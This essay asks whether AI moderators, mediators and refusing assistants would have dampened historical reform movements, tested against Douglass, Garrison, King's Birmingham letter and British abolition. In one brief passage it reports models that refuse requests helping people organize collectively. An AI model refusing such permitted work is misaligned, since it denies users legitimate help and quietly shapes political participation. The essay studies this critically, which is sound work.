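# Would a Calming AI Have Suppressed Abolition, Suffrage, Labor and Civil Rights Campaigns?

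## What do past reform campaigns have to do with AI that calms conflict?

A calming AI is a moderator, mediator or assistant that its makers reward or instruct to lower hostility, raise agreement or discourage rule-breaking. Such systems already answer insults on forums, draft statements for divided groups to endorse, and soften angry messages before their writers send them. The campaigns that ended slavery and legal segregation and won votes for women and rights for workers were seldom calm. Campaigners denounced their opponents, stopped work, boycotted businesses and broke laws, while many people who said they shared their aims asked them to be more moderate.

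Frederick Douglass, a famous orator who had escaped from slavery, attributed that request to an imagined listener in his speech *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*. He gave it to an antislavery society in Rochester, New York, on July 5, 1852. He told the mostly white audience that to the slave "your celebration is a sham; your boasted liberty, an unholy license". He called their prayers and hymns hypocrisy and accused the American church of siding with the oppressors.

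A mediator might have offered him wording like this (an invented example): "For many enslaved people this holiday is painful, and I hope we can talk about bringing the country closer to its ideals." This version is still about slavery, but it leaves out the accusation and the people he accused.

Software already makes edits of this kind. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four small language models to polish messages before sending. One model turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. After that model's edits, trained classifiers kept 42% of their ability to rank messages by toxicity and nearly all of their ability to identify the topic. Another model, which changed only about a tenth of each message, lost almost none of the signal, so the loss depends on how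 much the tool rewrites.

Douglass imagined a listener who advised him to "argue more, and denounce less" and promised that this would help his cause. He replied that nothing was left to argue. Virginia punished black men with death for seventy-two crimes and white men for only two of them, and Southern states forbade anyone to teach slaves to read. Nobody writes such laws for cattle, he reasoned, so the slaveholders had already conceded that the slave was a responsible human being. He wrote that "it is not light that is needed, but fire", because he thought the country lacked the will to act on what it knew.

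The dispute over whether harsh language hurts reform is much older than AI. In January 1831, the editor William Lloyd Garrison denied that his coarse invective was slowing emancipation, as the Massachusetts Historical Society's *The Liberator (first issue)* shows. He added that nobody tells a man whose house is on fire to give a moderate alarm (*William Lloyd Garrison Introduces The Liberator, 1831*).

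Both sides of that quarrel made a factual claim about what works, and either could have been wrong. Douglass also defended the Constitution as an antislavery document and ended on a note of hope, so a mediator could have kept much of what he said. How far did these reforms depend on conflict, and which campaigns would a calming AI have weakened? The history could count against calming or in its favor. If denunciation and disruption mostly drove away possible allies, the imagined listener was right, and a good mediator might have freed people sooner.

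### Tension, incivility, disruption and violence

People use "conflict" for at least four things, and a tool that reduces one of them may leave the others alone.

Tension is open, felt conflict over a grievance, whether or not anyone is rude or breaks a rule. The British campaign against the slave trade created a great deal of it by polite means. Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that campaigners formed a national society in 1787, held public meetings, printed testimony, and gathered millions of names on petitions to Parliament. Petitioning was legal and courteous, but the signers were telling a trading nation that part of its trade was a crime.

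Incivility is speech or conduct that breaks the accepted manners of a time and place. Douglass's speech was uncivil in this sense, but it stopped no business, broke no law and hurt nobody. Edyvane (2020) argues in *Incivility as Dissent* that rude behavior is sometimes disguised dissent. Rudeness also differs from intolerance, a distinction Oh and Downey (2025) make in *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?* when they critique Google's software for scoring toxic language. A planter could defend slavery in a polite letter, and a tool that scored only tone would pass it.

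Disruption means interrupting ordinary business, as a strike, sit-in, boycott or blockade does. It can be nonviolent, and it can be legal. In the bus boycott of 1955–56 in Montgomery, Alabama, black residents stayed off the city's segregated buses, which required no insults or violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that the violence came from white opponents.

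Violence is physical harm to people, or the threat of it. Enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South used it when they fought back against their masters. Damage to property needs a separate term. The British suffragist Emmeline Pankhurst defended window-smashing and arson in a 1913 speech, and some theorists cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classify such acts as neither violent nor nonviolent.

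Nearly every campaign involves tension. Bad manners, disruption and violence can each occur without the others, as Rochester and Montgomery show, though a campaigner who hits someone will usually break manners too. The clearest case of violence on its own comes from the defenders of slavery. When a master whipped an enslaved person, he did terrible harm, but in that time and place he broke no accepted manners and interrupted no business.

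Whether a protest is legal is a separate question from whether it is calm or harmful. Suffragists broke the law by quietly casting ballots, and a lawful strike by ambulance crews may hurt more people than petty vandalism does. An AI that judges acts by legality will therefore pick out different ones from an AI that judges by tone, and neither will reliably pick out the harmful ones.

### The argument, and what would count against it

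The worry about calming AI can be set out in four lines:

1. The end of slavery, votes for women, labor rights and civil rights were moral gains.
2. These reforms needed conflict.
3. A calming AI would have reduced that conflict.
4. So a calming AI can block moral gains.

The conclusion follows only if the second and third lines are about the same kind of conflict. If a reform needed a boycott and the AI only removes swearing, both lines sound true, but they don't show that the AI would have hindered the reform.

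Few readers will dispute the first premise, but the reason for accepting it matters. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can tell moral progress from mere change without favoring the answer they already hold. Anderson proposes looking at how the change happened. If a society changed its norms by learning, through reducing bias or trying out new ways of living, that is some reason to think the new norms are better. But Anderson also counts resistance by the oppressed among the things that correct bias, so anyone who calls a reform progress because it came through resistance has assumed the second premise in arguing for the first. It is safer to rest the first premise on what the reforms did, such as ending the ownership of people. Selection is still a problem for this premise, because some disruptive movements lost and others won things people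 now regret.

The second premise could mean that the reform would never have come without conflict (the strong reading) or that conflict brought it sooner (the weak reading). The weak reading still matters, because a ten-year delay is a large part of an enslaved person's life, but it supports only the conclusion that a calming AI can delay moral gains. Evidence on the premise comes from histories of the four movements and from statistical studies of protest, votes and opinion. The best-known statement of the premise is Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1963 complaint against moderates, meaning people who accept a reform's aim, or say they do, but object to its methods or timing.

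Anderson defends resistance but has also helped to make a serious case for calming conflict. In *Can We Talk?*, Anderson argues that people who hear every concern from another group as an attack on their own standing will resist the facts to escape shame and blame. If that was also true in the 1850s, some of Douglass's fiery rhetoric was ineffective or even counterproductive.

The third premise depends on the kind of calming AI. A hostility reducer succeeds when language becomes less toxic or angry. The Reddit bots in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026), for example, reply to insults with lines such as "please keep it civil". An agreement seeker tries to reach a statement that the participants endorse, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does by drafting group statements on divisive issues. A rule-keeper declines to help people break rules,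 whatever the merits of the rule. A violence-only de-escalator intervenes against threats and physical harm but leaves anger, insult and nonviolent disruption alone.

These systems would affect different parts of a campaign. Tools for online discussion focus on rationality and civility, according to Carstens and Friess (2024) in *AI Within Online Discussions*, and some evidence suggests that civility can rise without disagreement falling. When Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) added AI mediators to simulated Reddit quarrels in *From Moderation to Mediation*, toxic words and exclamation marks decreased but argumentativeness hardly changed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that online political discussion became more polarized in content but more civil after ChatGPT arrived. An AI that reduced hostility in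 this way might have softened Douglass's language without affecting the petitioners of 1787.

AI systems that seek agreement and assistants that refuse requests raise a different concern. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects that a system built for consensus will underweight dissent by design. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes Chinese-developed models that refuse requests far more often when the requests are likely to help people act together than when they only state a political position. Such refusals bear more on organizing a boycott than on the tone of a speech.

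No calming AI existed in 1852 or 1955, so the best historical evidence for the third premise comes from people who tried to calm conflict. They include strike mediators and officials who asked for a cooling-off period, which is an agreed or imposed pause in protests or strikes meant to let talks proceed. These cases first show whether calming dampened a campaign, meaning it made the campaign's acts rarer, milder or less visible. Whether the reform then suffered is a separate question, because a dampened campaign may still win.

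One true case is enough to show that a calming AI *can* block a moral gain. It would take much more to show that such systems do so often, or that the loss outweighs the harm they prevent, since the same software would also dampen campaigns for bad causes.

### Five ways in which conflict might produce reform

The second premise also needs a mechanism. There are five candidates, and a campaign may use several at once.

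Conflict can win attention. Hayward (2020) argues in *Disruption* that disruption matters most because it breaks into "motivated ignorance", the habit of not looking at wrongs in which one has a part. On this account, people first withdraw their cooperation together, which exposes a hidden conflict and makes bystanders take sides. The changed agenda then gives the weaker party room to negotiate. This can happen even if the public dislikes the protesters. Hayward (2020) reports in *This is What Democracy Looks Like!* that when Gallup asked Americans in late 1951 to name the country's most important problem, fewer than one in two hundred named civil rights or race. That share rose after Montgomery and peaked just after the Birmingham and Selma campaigns of the 1960s. These answers don't measure support for the protests, since a respondent could name "the racial problem" and still want the marches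 to stop.

Conflict can also make a practice harder to keep than to change. Boycotts and strikes reduce a business's revenue whatever its owner thinks of the people taking part. Some philosophers hold that civil disobedience should persuade, not coerce. King came to think that appeals to conscience were not enough without some coercive power, and that coercion could be nonviolent.

A third possibility is that conflict exposes repression. Disciplined protesters break an unjust rule or march, the authorities or a mob attack them, and onlookers see the force that had kept the unjust practice in place. Even the mildest kind of calming AI, one that de-escalates only violence, would therefore remove the scene that shocked the public if it protected the marchers by restraining their attackers.

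Radicals may make moderates look acceptable. An official who would have refused to deal with a cautious group may agree to once a more alarming group appears. But the public may also blame the cautious group for what the alarming one does. Scholars use the term "radical flank effect" for any change, good or bad, that a movement's radical wing makes to support for its moderate wing.

Finally, conflict may force the defenders of a practice to justify it, which is Anderson's own explanation of why argument needs contention. In the passage that Tam quotes, Anderson writes that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. One of Anderson's cases is the French philosopher Condorcet, a sincere abolitionist who agreed that human rights ruled out slavery. He still argued for gradual emancipation because he imagined that people freed at once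 would form mobs and take revenge. Anderson thinks his imagination failed because he lived far from the enslaved and held a much higher social position. Where enslaved people ran away, broke tools and fought back, the authorities had to face the masters' abuses and conceded some rights, including free Saturday afternoons and a formal right to complain.

Tam doubts that this explains Britain. Enslaved people in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the British campaign, and most of those who signed petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. Many of them arguably already knew that slavery was wrong. Tam argues that the change was in their shared sense of what national honor required. This account is more favorable to calming AI, since a skilled mediator could also appeal to who "we" are. But the campaign worked by turning collective apathy into collective shame, and a tool that steers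 people away from blame might have preserved the appeal to honor without producing the shame.

### The four movements in outline

Britain abolished the slave trade and slavery itself in two separate steps, and the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, asks what caused each.

| Movement | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition, Britain | 1807 | Parliament outlaws the slave trade |
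| | 1833 | Parliament votes to end slavery in most of the empire |
| Abolition, United States | 1865 | The Thirteenth Amendment ends slavery |
| Women's suffrage, Britain | 1918 | Women over 30 who meet a property qualification gain the vote |
| | 1928 | Women gain the vote on the same terms as men |
| Women's suffrage, United States | 1920 | The Nineteenth Amendment bars denial of the vote on account of sex |
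| Labor, United States | 1935 | The National Labor Relations Act protects union organizing, bargaining and strikes |
| | 1938 | The Fair Labor Standards Act sets a federal minimum wage and restricts child labor |
| Civil rights, United States | 1954 | The Supreme Court rules against segregated public schools |
| | 1964 | The Civil Rights Act bans segregation in public accommodations and discrimination in employment |
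| | 1965 | The Voting Rights Act bans racial discrimination in voting |

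## What was King's complaint against moderates who preferred order to justice?

On April 12, 1963, eight white clergymen asked black residents of Birmingham, Alabama, to stop supporting the civil rights demonstrations there. Police arrested Martin Luther King Jr. the same day for defying a court order against the protests. He read the clergymen's statement in jail and began writing a reply on scraps of paper.

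### What the clergymen asked for

Bishop Charles Carpenter, Rabbi Milton Grafman and six other clergymen signed the open letter *Statement by Alabama Clergymen* (1963), also known as "A Call for Unity". They did not name King, but they called demonstrations led partly by outsiders "unwise and untimely". They wrote that people denied their rights should press their case in the courts and in negotiations among local leaders, "and not in the streets". They wanted Birmingham's own citizens, black and white, to negotiate because those citizens knew the city. They urged the police and the public to stay calm. They also asked for patience, saying they understood why people were impatient but thought Birmingham had reached "days of new hope".

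The clergymen held the demonstrators partly responsible for other people's violence, since they objected to actions that incite hatred "however technically peaceful those actions may be". They did not mention segregation or ask any official or shopkeeper to change anything by any particular date.

The clergymen had made a similar appeal in January, after Governor George Wallace promised segregation forever in his inaugural speech. According to the summary in Dallas Baptist University's *A Call for Unity*, they wrote that citizens must obey court decisions and that every human being is entitled to basic rights. In Alabama, this was advice to segregationists, who answered with hate mail. Within three months, the clergymen had told both sides to respect the courts. This consistency is the most attractive thing about their position, and King had to explain why he still rejected that position.

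### King's argument

King (1963), in *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, listed four steps in a nonviolent campaign: finding out whether there is an injustice, negotiating, "self-purification", and direct action such as sit-ins and marches. He said the campaigners had already completed the first three. He wrote that Birmingham had more unsolved bombings of black homes and churches than any other American city. In negotiations the previous September, merchants had promised to take down the humiliating racial signs in their stores, and the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth and other local black leaders had agreed in return to a moratorium on demonstrations. A few signs came down briefly and went up again, and the rest were never removed.

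Volunteers went through self-purification, attending workshops and asking themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back. The organizers chose the Easter shopping season so that a boycott would hurt the merchants. They then postponed the protests twice to keep them out of the mayoral election and its runoff.

The clergymen were therefore recommending something that black leaders had already tried. The September moratorium was a cooling-off period, and the protesters gave up seven months of pressure for a promise that the merchants broke.

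King told the clergymen they were "quite right" to call for negotiation, and said that direct action was meant to bring it about by making a community that had constantly refused to talk too uncomfortable to go on refusing. He took from the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr the idea that groups behave worse than individuals, and added that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily. The movement, he wrote, had not made a single gain without "determined legal and nonviolent pressure". That is a sweeping claim about history, but such pressure presumably includes lawsuits, so the claim does not imply that every gain required disruption. A mediator who sent people to court would have left some of that pressure in place.

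The clergymen feared that the protests would provoke violence. King replied that this was like condemning a man who has been robbed because his money tempted the robber. He also denied that protesters create tension. They "merely bring to the surface the hidden tension that is already alive", he wrote, and he compared injustice to a boil that must be opened before it can heal. Yet earlier in the letter he had said that direct action seeks to "foster such a tension" that people can no longer ignore the issue.

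These two statements are consistent only if "tension" has two meanings. One is the injury and resentment that existed before the marches, which the demonstrators exposed. The other is the open conflict, which white residents could also feel and which the demonstrators mostly created. Someone who judged Birmingham by how angrily its citizens spoke to one another in public might have thought it more peaceful before the marches than during them.

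King called that kind of quiet negative peace, the absence of tension, and contrasted it with positive peace, the presence of justice. He had drawn the same contrast seven years earlier in a sermon, *When Peace Becomes Obnoxious* (King, 1956). NorCal MLK Foundation's *The Time for Justice* recounts that the sermon was prompted by the University of Alabama's expulsion of Autherine Lucy, the first African American it had formally admitted. The university expelled her to restore calm among white residents. Measured by the number of angry incidents, the expulsion succeeded, because it removed the person those residents were angry about.

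This is the background to King's complaint about the "white moderate", who says he shares the goal but feels entitled to set the timetable for another man's freedom. King had "almost" concluded that such people were a greater obstacle than the Ku Klux Klan. The comparison is hard to take literally after the bombings he had just listed. His more defensible point is that lukewarm acceptance is bewildering, because campaigners know what to expect from an enemy, but a friend who always counsels delay can hold them up for years.

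A white Texan had written to King that equal rights would come eventually and that he was in "too great a religious hurry". King answered that time is neutral and either side can use it, and he thought people of ill will had used it better. For black Americans, "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". This refutes the Texan's argument, which relied on time in general, but it is less effective against the clergymen, who were relying on an election held ten days before they wrote.

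King wanted white Southerners to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation while he and his followers broke other laws, and he admitted that this looked paradoxical. He answered by distinguishing just laws from unjust ones. A law is unjust, he argued, if it degrades human personality or binds a minority but not the majority that made it. A law can also be unjust because the people it binds had no vote in making it, as in Alabama, where some counties had a black majority but not one registered black voter. Officials can also apply a fair law unfairly, as when they use a parade permit rule to stop peaceful protest.

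A segregationist could also claim to have applied the first of these tests and reached the opposite answer. The tests about who is bound and who could vote are harder to abuse, because anyone can check them against the statute book and the voter rolls. An outsider can use them to distinguish the marchers from Governor Wallace without sharing King's theology.

King also said that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness ...". He thought that someone who went to jail on those terms, to arouse the community's conscience, showed the highest respect for law. This condition fits what he asked of people in Birmingham better than it fits some of the other lawbreaking he admired. He praised the Boston Tea Party, whose participants destroyed property and in many cases disguised themselves, and he said he would have helped Jews in Hitler's Germany, which usually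 required secrecy.

### How much incivility does King's "creative tension" allow?

In the version of the letter he published in 1964, King defended "constructive, nonviolent tension", which people often call "creative tension", and he set limits to it. He opposed violent tension. He rejected both the "hatred and despair" he saw in black nationalist groups and the complacency of black people who had adjusted to segregation. He also ruled out evading the law, which he said would lead to anarchy.

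A black student who sat down at a white lunch counter was uncivil by the manners of the segregated South, however politely she ordered her coffee. King endorsed that kind of incivility without reservation. He also endorsed harsh accusation and practiced it. He called the clergymen men of "genuine good will" at the start of the letter and apologized for any unreasonable impatience at the end, but in between he accused white churchmen of mouthing "pious irrelevancies and sanctimonious trivialities".

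King did not endorse abuse. Volunteers in Birmingham signed a pledge to treat friend and foe with ordinary courtesy and to refrain from violence of the tongue as well as the fist. A mediator who removed name-calling from a volunteer's leaflet would have been enforcing the movement's own rules. Software that screened for offensive words might still have flagged King's letter, because he repeated the racial slur that white people used in place of a black man's name. He was reporting an insult, and a filter that could not recognize this would have removed part of his evidence.

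King also wrote that Black Americans had pent-up resentments and would turn to violence if they could not release them in nonviolent ways. He called this "a fact of history" but gave no cases. If he was right, an AI that discouraged marches could bring about the violence it was meant to prevent. Testing his claim would require comparing places where the authorities blocked peaceful protest with places where they left it alone.

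### The case for waiting

The clergymen had a better reason for delay than King's letter suggests. Southern Jewish Life's *Rabbi Grafman, Dr. King and the Letter from Birmingham Jail* (2013), which draws largely on the memories of Grafman's son, describes a long local effort to remove Eugene "Bull" Connor, the segregationist who controlled the police. In August 1962, reformers collected signatures at polling places for a new form of city government, and armed guards protected the petitions overnight. Voters narrowly approved the change in November. On April 2, 1963, Albert Boutwell, considered more moderate, beat Connor for mayor with 58% of the vote.

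The demonstrations began the next day. Connor refused to leave office, and Birmingham had two rival governments for almost two months while the courts decided between them. US Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the evangelist Billy Graham and *The Washington Post* also thought the protests were badly timed. Some of the city's black residents opposed them too.

King replied that Boutwell was gentler than Connor but was also a segregationist, and that the new administration would need as much prodding as the old one. Nobody can know what Boutwell would have done if the protesters had waited. The merchants' broken promise is some evidence about Birmingham's businessmen, but little about a government that had not yet taken office. The clergymen's request was weak because it set no deadline and no consequence for missing one. They could have asked for a delay until the courts had seated the new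 council and promised to join the marches if the signs were still up in July.

The organizers had another reason not to wait, which King left out of his letter. According to Southern Jewish Life, Shuttlesworth wanted King in Birmingham because he expected Connor to overreact and put the city on front pages across the country. In *If Only the Prolife Movement Were So Favored*, Horton summarizes research by the historian S. Jonathan Bass, who found that creating such events for the press was an explicit goal of the campaign. The clergymen hoped to make progress once Connor was gone, but the campaign needed a dramatic confrontation, and Connor could help produce one.

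**Joseph H. Jackson's case for law and order.** Jackson, a black minister born in Mississippi in 1900, made some of the strongest objections to King's methods. He was president of the National Baptist Convention, which had some six million black American members. Hitchmough, in *Missions of Patriotism*, reports that Jackson sent King two checks for $1,000 during the Montgomery bus boycott. By 1961, however, Jackson was speaking out against the student sit-ins. That year the convention split, partly over civil rights, and King joined the breakaway group.

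Jackson set out his alternative in his 1964 *Address to 84th Annual Session of the National Baptist Convention*. He wanted what King wanted, a country with only first-class citizens. But he argued that no minority can win by confronting the majority directly with kinds of pressure that the majority has in abundance. He said a minority's best hope is the country's just laws, and its most important weapon is the ballot. Boycotts, he said, hurt the poor as well as the rich and build nothing. He argued that if black customers had enough money to damage a store by staying away, they could pool it and open their own. He also thought that ill will would make it even harder for segregationists to give up a lifelong belief. In his 1962 address, included in *Participating in the Struggle of America*, he granted that protest had achieved "much good" but called on his listeners to go "from protest to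 production".

His argument about minorities is sound in that Black Alabamians could not have overpowered white Alabamians. But King's aim was to put the case before "the conscience of the local and the national community" while costing particular merchants their Easter sales. A minority can win that way if powerful outsiders take its side, and it will probably lose if the protests turn them against it. So the disagreement is about how onlookers react to disruption, which researchers can study.

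The advice to vote had a more obvious problem, because black residents could not vote out officials who kept all of them off the voter rolls. Jackson cited the Civil Rights Act, which Congress had passed that year, as evidence that American institutions could correct themselves, but King's supporters could cite it as evidence that marches work.

Jackson later contradicted King's account of tension. In *Unholy Shadows and Freedom's Holy Light*, Jackson (1967) wrote of King's 1966 campaign in Chicago that nonviolence "helped to create tensions and, after these tensions, came violence". This sequence does not prove that the tensions caused the violence, and King would have asked who was violent. Jackson had sincere reasons for preferring order, but Hitchmough adds that his statements helped the city administration to discredit King.

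Bass's *Blessed Are the Peacemakers* is the first comprehensive history of King's letter and the eight clergymen he addressed it to. Bass defends them, contending, according to Nunnelley (2001), that all eight shared King's goals of racial justice and black equality and disagreed only about how to reach them. Several took risks. Earl Stallings, a Baptist pastor, welcomed black worshippers to his church, and King praised him for it in the letter. Segregationists forced the Presbyterian Edward Ramage out of his pulpit in 1965. The Catholic bishop Joseph Durick became a civil rights campaigner and, as Associated Press (2018) reports, was the only white person on the platform at a memorial for King in Memphis.

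Bass also thinks that King used the eight men. King never sent them the letter, and The Christian Century describes its real target as white moderates in general, including President Kennedy. The clergymen looked worse because they had praised the police for their calm in mid-April, and most readers saw King's reply only after Connor had turned dogs and fire hoses on children in May. King conceded that the police had been fairly disciplined in public, though he also described dogs biting unarmed protesters and officers beating prisoners. He objected to praising calm policing that served segregation.

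Garrow (2001), in *Many Birminghams*, rejects part of this defense, arguing that at least two of the eight seem to have been segregationists. Carpenter denounced the 1954 school ruling and called the 1965 march from Selma to Montgomery "a foolish business and sad waste of time". Bass himself acknowledges that the Methodist bishop Nolan Harmon never changed his position on segregation. Another Methodist, Paul Hardin, told Bass in 1992 that most of King's arguments had been right and that white ministers should have done more.

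Bass restores the reputations of some of the eight, but he does not refute King, who had granted their good will and criticized their advice. It is more revealing that Carpenter and Durick, who disagreed about integration, could both sign a statement about how people should behave in the meantime. Groups often reach agreement by leaving out the question that divides them, and an AI that seeks agreement could easily do the same. It would also matter whom the AI consulted. The eight signers were all white, and the people they were asking to wait had no part in the wording.

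### How later readers tamed King

King's letter now has a different use. The political theorist Erin Pineda argues in *Seeing Like an Activist* that the familiar story of the civil rights movement often serves as "a means of scolding activists and quieting dissent". In that story, protesters were polite, appealed to principles everyone shared, and went to jail to show their loyalty to the legal system. Pineda traces the story partly to philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s such as John Rawls, who sympathized with the movement and wanted to defend it against the charge of lawlessness. She explains in *A Symposium on Erin R. Pineda's Seeing Like an Activist* (Delmas, Livingston and colleagues, 2024) that these philosophers asked when citizens of a basically just democracy may break the law, and so took for granted that the segregated United States was one.

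Pineda's best evidence comes from the student sit-ins of 1960–61 and the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. Many of these activists refused bail and served their sentences. In *Disobedience and Seeing Like an Activist* (Pineda and Celikates, 2023), she says their records show that they explained this as defiance, because paying bail would have meant funding their jailers. Rawls would read their choice as respect for the legal system, but they saw it as a break with that system.

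The tamed King has some basis in what he wrote. He said that accepting the penalty shows respect for law, and Pineda grants that some activists saw their protests that way. But people who quote only that sentence leave out the boycott timed for Easter and the attack on moderates. Bertram (2022), in *Book Note*, observes that others then use this tamed King to discipline later movements such as Black Lives Matter. An assistant that had learned this version could cite King when advising protesters to be less disruptive, which is roughly what the eight clergymen advised King.

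### Which of the clergymen's requests would a mediator repeat?

A mediator would repeat the call for open negotiation, and King would have agreed. It would probably also want local people to take part, although a strict version of that rule would have excluded King, whom a local group had invited. Even an AI that intervened only against violence would ask the police and the public for restraint. A rule-keeper would send the protesters to the courts and refuse to help plan a march that a judge had forbidden. A hostility reducer would have no particular reason to object to the march if the marchers were courteous.

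A mediator seeking agreement would be most tempted to ask protesters to stop demonstrating during the talks, because the request sounds neutral and makes the meeting more pleasant. The protesters would give up their leverage at once in return for only a promise from the merchants. Birmingham's black leaders had accepted that bargain the previous September. A mediator who knew this could still propose a pause, on the condition that the stores' segregation signs came down first and that demonstrations would resume if the signs went back up.

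## Did the abolition of slavery depend on confrontation?

King claimed that pressure had won every gain of his movement. Frederick Douglass had said in 1857 that the same was true of the whole history of liberty. Abolition is a good test of Douglass's claim because Britain and the United States ended slavery in such different ways. Parliament paid the slaveholders and freed about 800,000 people by statute. The United States freed four million people during and just after a civil war that killed about 700,000 soldiers.

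### Petitions, sugar and the word "gradually"

In 1783, a British court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans overboard. The Lord Chief Justice said the case was "the same as if horses had been thrown overboard". That year the House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the slave trade. Within a decade, the House voted overwhelmingly to abolish the trade (Morgan, 2010).

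A mass campaign came in between. According to History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution*, by 1792 artisans and their wives were wearing the antislavery symbol, and petitions to Parliament carried hundreds of thousands of signatures. Several hundred thousand people also gave up West Indian sugar. The boycott was disruptive, but people could join it without being rude or breaking a law. It probably did the planters little financial harm, because the slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had made sugar scarce and expensive. Its main effect was to make people discuss slavery at home.

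The Commons then adopted a compromise that an agreement seeker might have suggested. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually" to the motion of William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament. The amended motion passed by 230 votes to 85. The House of Lords stalled, war with revolutionary France made popular campaigns look dangerous, and the trade continued for another fifteen years, during which British ships carried several hundred thousand more Africans across the Atlantic. Dundas's defenders point out that the Commons had rejected an unqualified motion in 1791, so a stronger one might have failed too, but his amendment still let members condemn the trade without stopping it.

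In 1806 the campaigners broke the deadlock by backing a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to enemy and foreign colonies. Its sponsors presented it as a war measure and said little about the humanitarian case. It ended a large part of the trade, and the full ban followed in 1807. This is the best evidence in the British record for a less confrontational approach. But Parliament had been hearing the moral case for almost twenty years by then, and Tam argues that neither economic interest nor an internal or external threat explains the final vote.

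The ban left slavery itself in place, and Wilberforce wanted it to continue for a while. An Acton Institute essay on the compromises of British abolition quotes him writing in 1807 that "our poor degraded Negro Slaves" were not yet ready for freedom.

Gradual improvement got a fair trial after 1823, when campaigners regrouped to seek better treatment for enslaved people. The government asked the colonies to stop the whipping of women and to keep whips out of the fields, but in most colonies it left the laws to the planters' own assemblies. Many supporters of this approach wanted to avoid another revolution like Haiti's. *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline* (Bell-Romero, 2025) describes Cambridge activists who hoped to achieve abolition slowly and without rebellion.

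The planters' assemblies mostly stalled or refused. In Demerara, now part of Guyana, enslaved people heard rumors that their masters were withholding freedom that the king had granted, and thousands rebelled in August 1823. The policy, which was meant to prevent revolt, had helped to cause one. The authorities blamed a missionary, John Smith, who was sentenced to death and died in prison. Many people in Britain came to see the suppression of the rebels as the persecution of fellow Christians, according to History Today's *Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries*.

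Radicals within the movement then pushed it to ask for more. The Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick published *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* in 1824, and women formed more than seventy antislavery associations over the next 15 years. The national society depended on these associations for money, and some threatened to withhold it unless the leaders stopped asking for gradual abolition. By 1830 the movement had adopted full emancipation as its goal.

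### The Jamaican revolt and the price of abolition

The largest revolt in the British Caribbean began as a strike. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, planned for enslaved people to stay away from work after Christmas 1831 unless their owners agreed to pay wages. Some of them burned plantations, and tens of thousands eventually joined the revolt. The rebels killed about fourteen white people. Soldiers and courts killed more than 500 rebels, and white mobs wrecked the missionaries' chapels. Several missionaries then traveled to Britain and told the public and Parliament what they had seen.

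Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, measured how slave revolts affected votes in Parliament across 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales. Members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if their constituencies had more residents who owned slaves in colonies where revolts had broken out. Leon-Ablan estimates that the revolts account for between 37 and 43 votes.

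Records from Jamaica suggest why members elected by slaveholders' neighbors voted to free the slaves. After a large revolt, the price of slaves and the colony's exports fell, while the colony spent more on soldiers and police and took on more debt. Owners whose slaves were losing value had a reason to accept compensation while it was on offer. Candidates who had publicly pledged to support abolition did no better in the exposed constituencies. The extra votes for abolition came from members who had made no pledge, which fits private pressure from owners better than a change in voters' opinions.

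The estimate holds only if the exposed constituencies did not differ from the others in some other way that mattered. Leon-Ablan ran several checks for such differences, but no check can rule them out. The votes also did not decide the last stage, since the abolition bill passed its second reading unopposed in July 1833. The revolts more likely helped persuade the bill's opponents to bargain over its terms. They were not enough by themselves, because enslaved people had been rebelling for centuries. In 1831 Britain also had a mass movement that could use news of the revolts, and a year later an electoral reform brought new members into Parliament.

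The owners bargained well. They received £20 million, about 5% of Britain's annual output, while the people they had enslaved received nothing and had to keep working for them as "apprentices". The government first proposed twelve years of apprenticeship, and the Act allowed up to six. It ended in 1838 after another public campaign.

Britain reached its 1833 compromise on slavery through confrontation, much of which took place 4,000 miles from the people who voted. A good mediator could have drafted the settlement, with its payments and transition period, but planters had refused much milder terms ten years earlier, before the revolt in Jamaica and the call for immediate abolition made refusal riskier.

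### The Colonization Society and Garrison

The American Colonization Society, a national organization founded in 1816, pursued a conciliatory solution by proposing to send free black Americans to Africa. Its supporters included both slaveholders, such as Henry Clay and James Madison, and sincere opponents of slavery. They could work together because the society asked no owner to free anyone. Some members hoped owners would free more people if those freed left the country, while others simply wanted free black people gone.

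In January 1817, about 3,000 black Philadelphians met in a church to discuss the society's plan to move them, and they rejected it.

The American Colonization Society founded Liberia, which became independent in 1847. Over about fifty years, the society sent some 13,000 people there, many of whom died of disease soon after they arrived. About 6,000 of them had been slaves whose owners freed them on condition that they leave, and some of those owners would probably never have listened to an angrier appeal. But the enslaved population of the United States grew by about 60,000 a year between 1820 and 1860, so the society moved fewer people in its entire history than were added to that population every three months. Its moderation also failed to reassure politicians from Georgia and South Carolina, who attacked it as a threat to slavery when it asked Congress for money in 1827.

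William Lloyd Garrison was an early supporter of colonization, according to Teaching American History's *To the Public*. By the time he launched *The Liberator* in January 1831, he had turned against colonization and gradual emancipation. In the first issue, he asked God, the country and the slaves to forgive him for having endorsed gradualism. He promised to be "as harsh as truth, and as uncompromising as justice".

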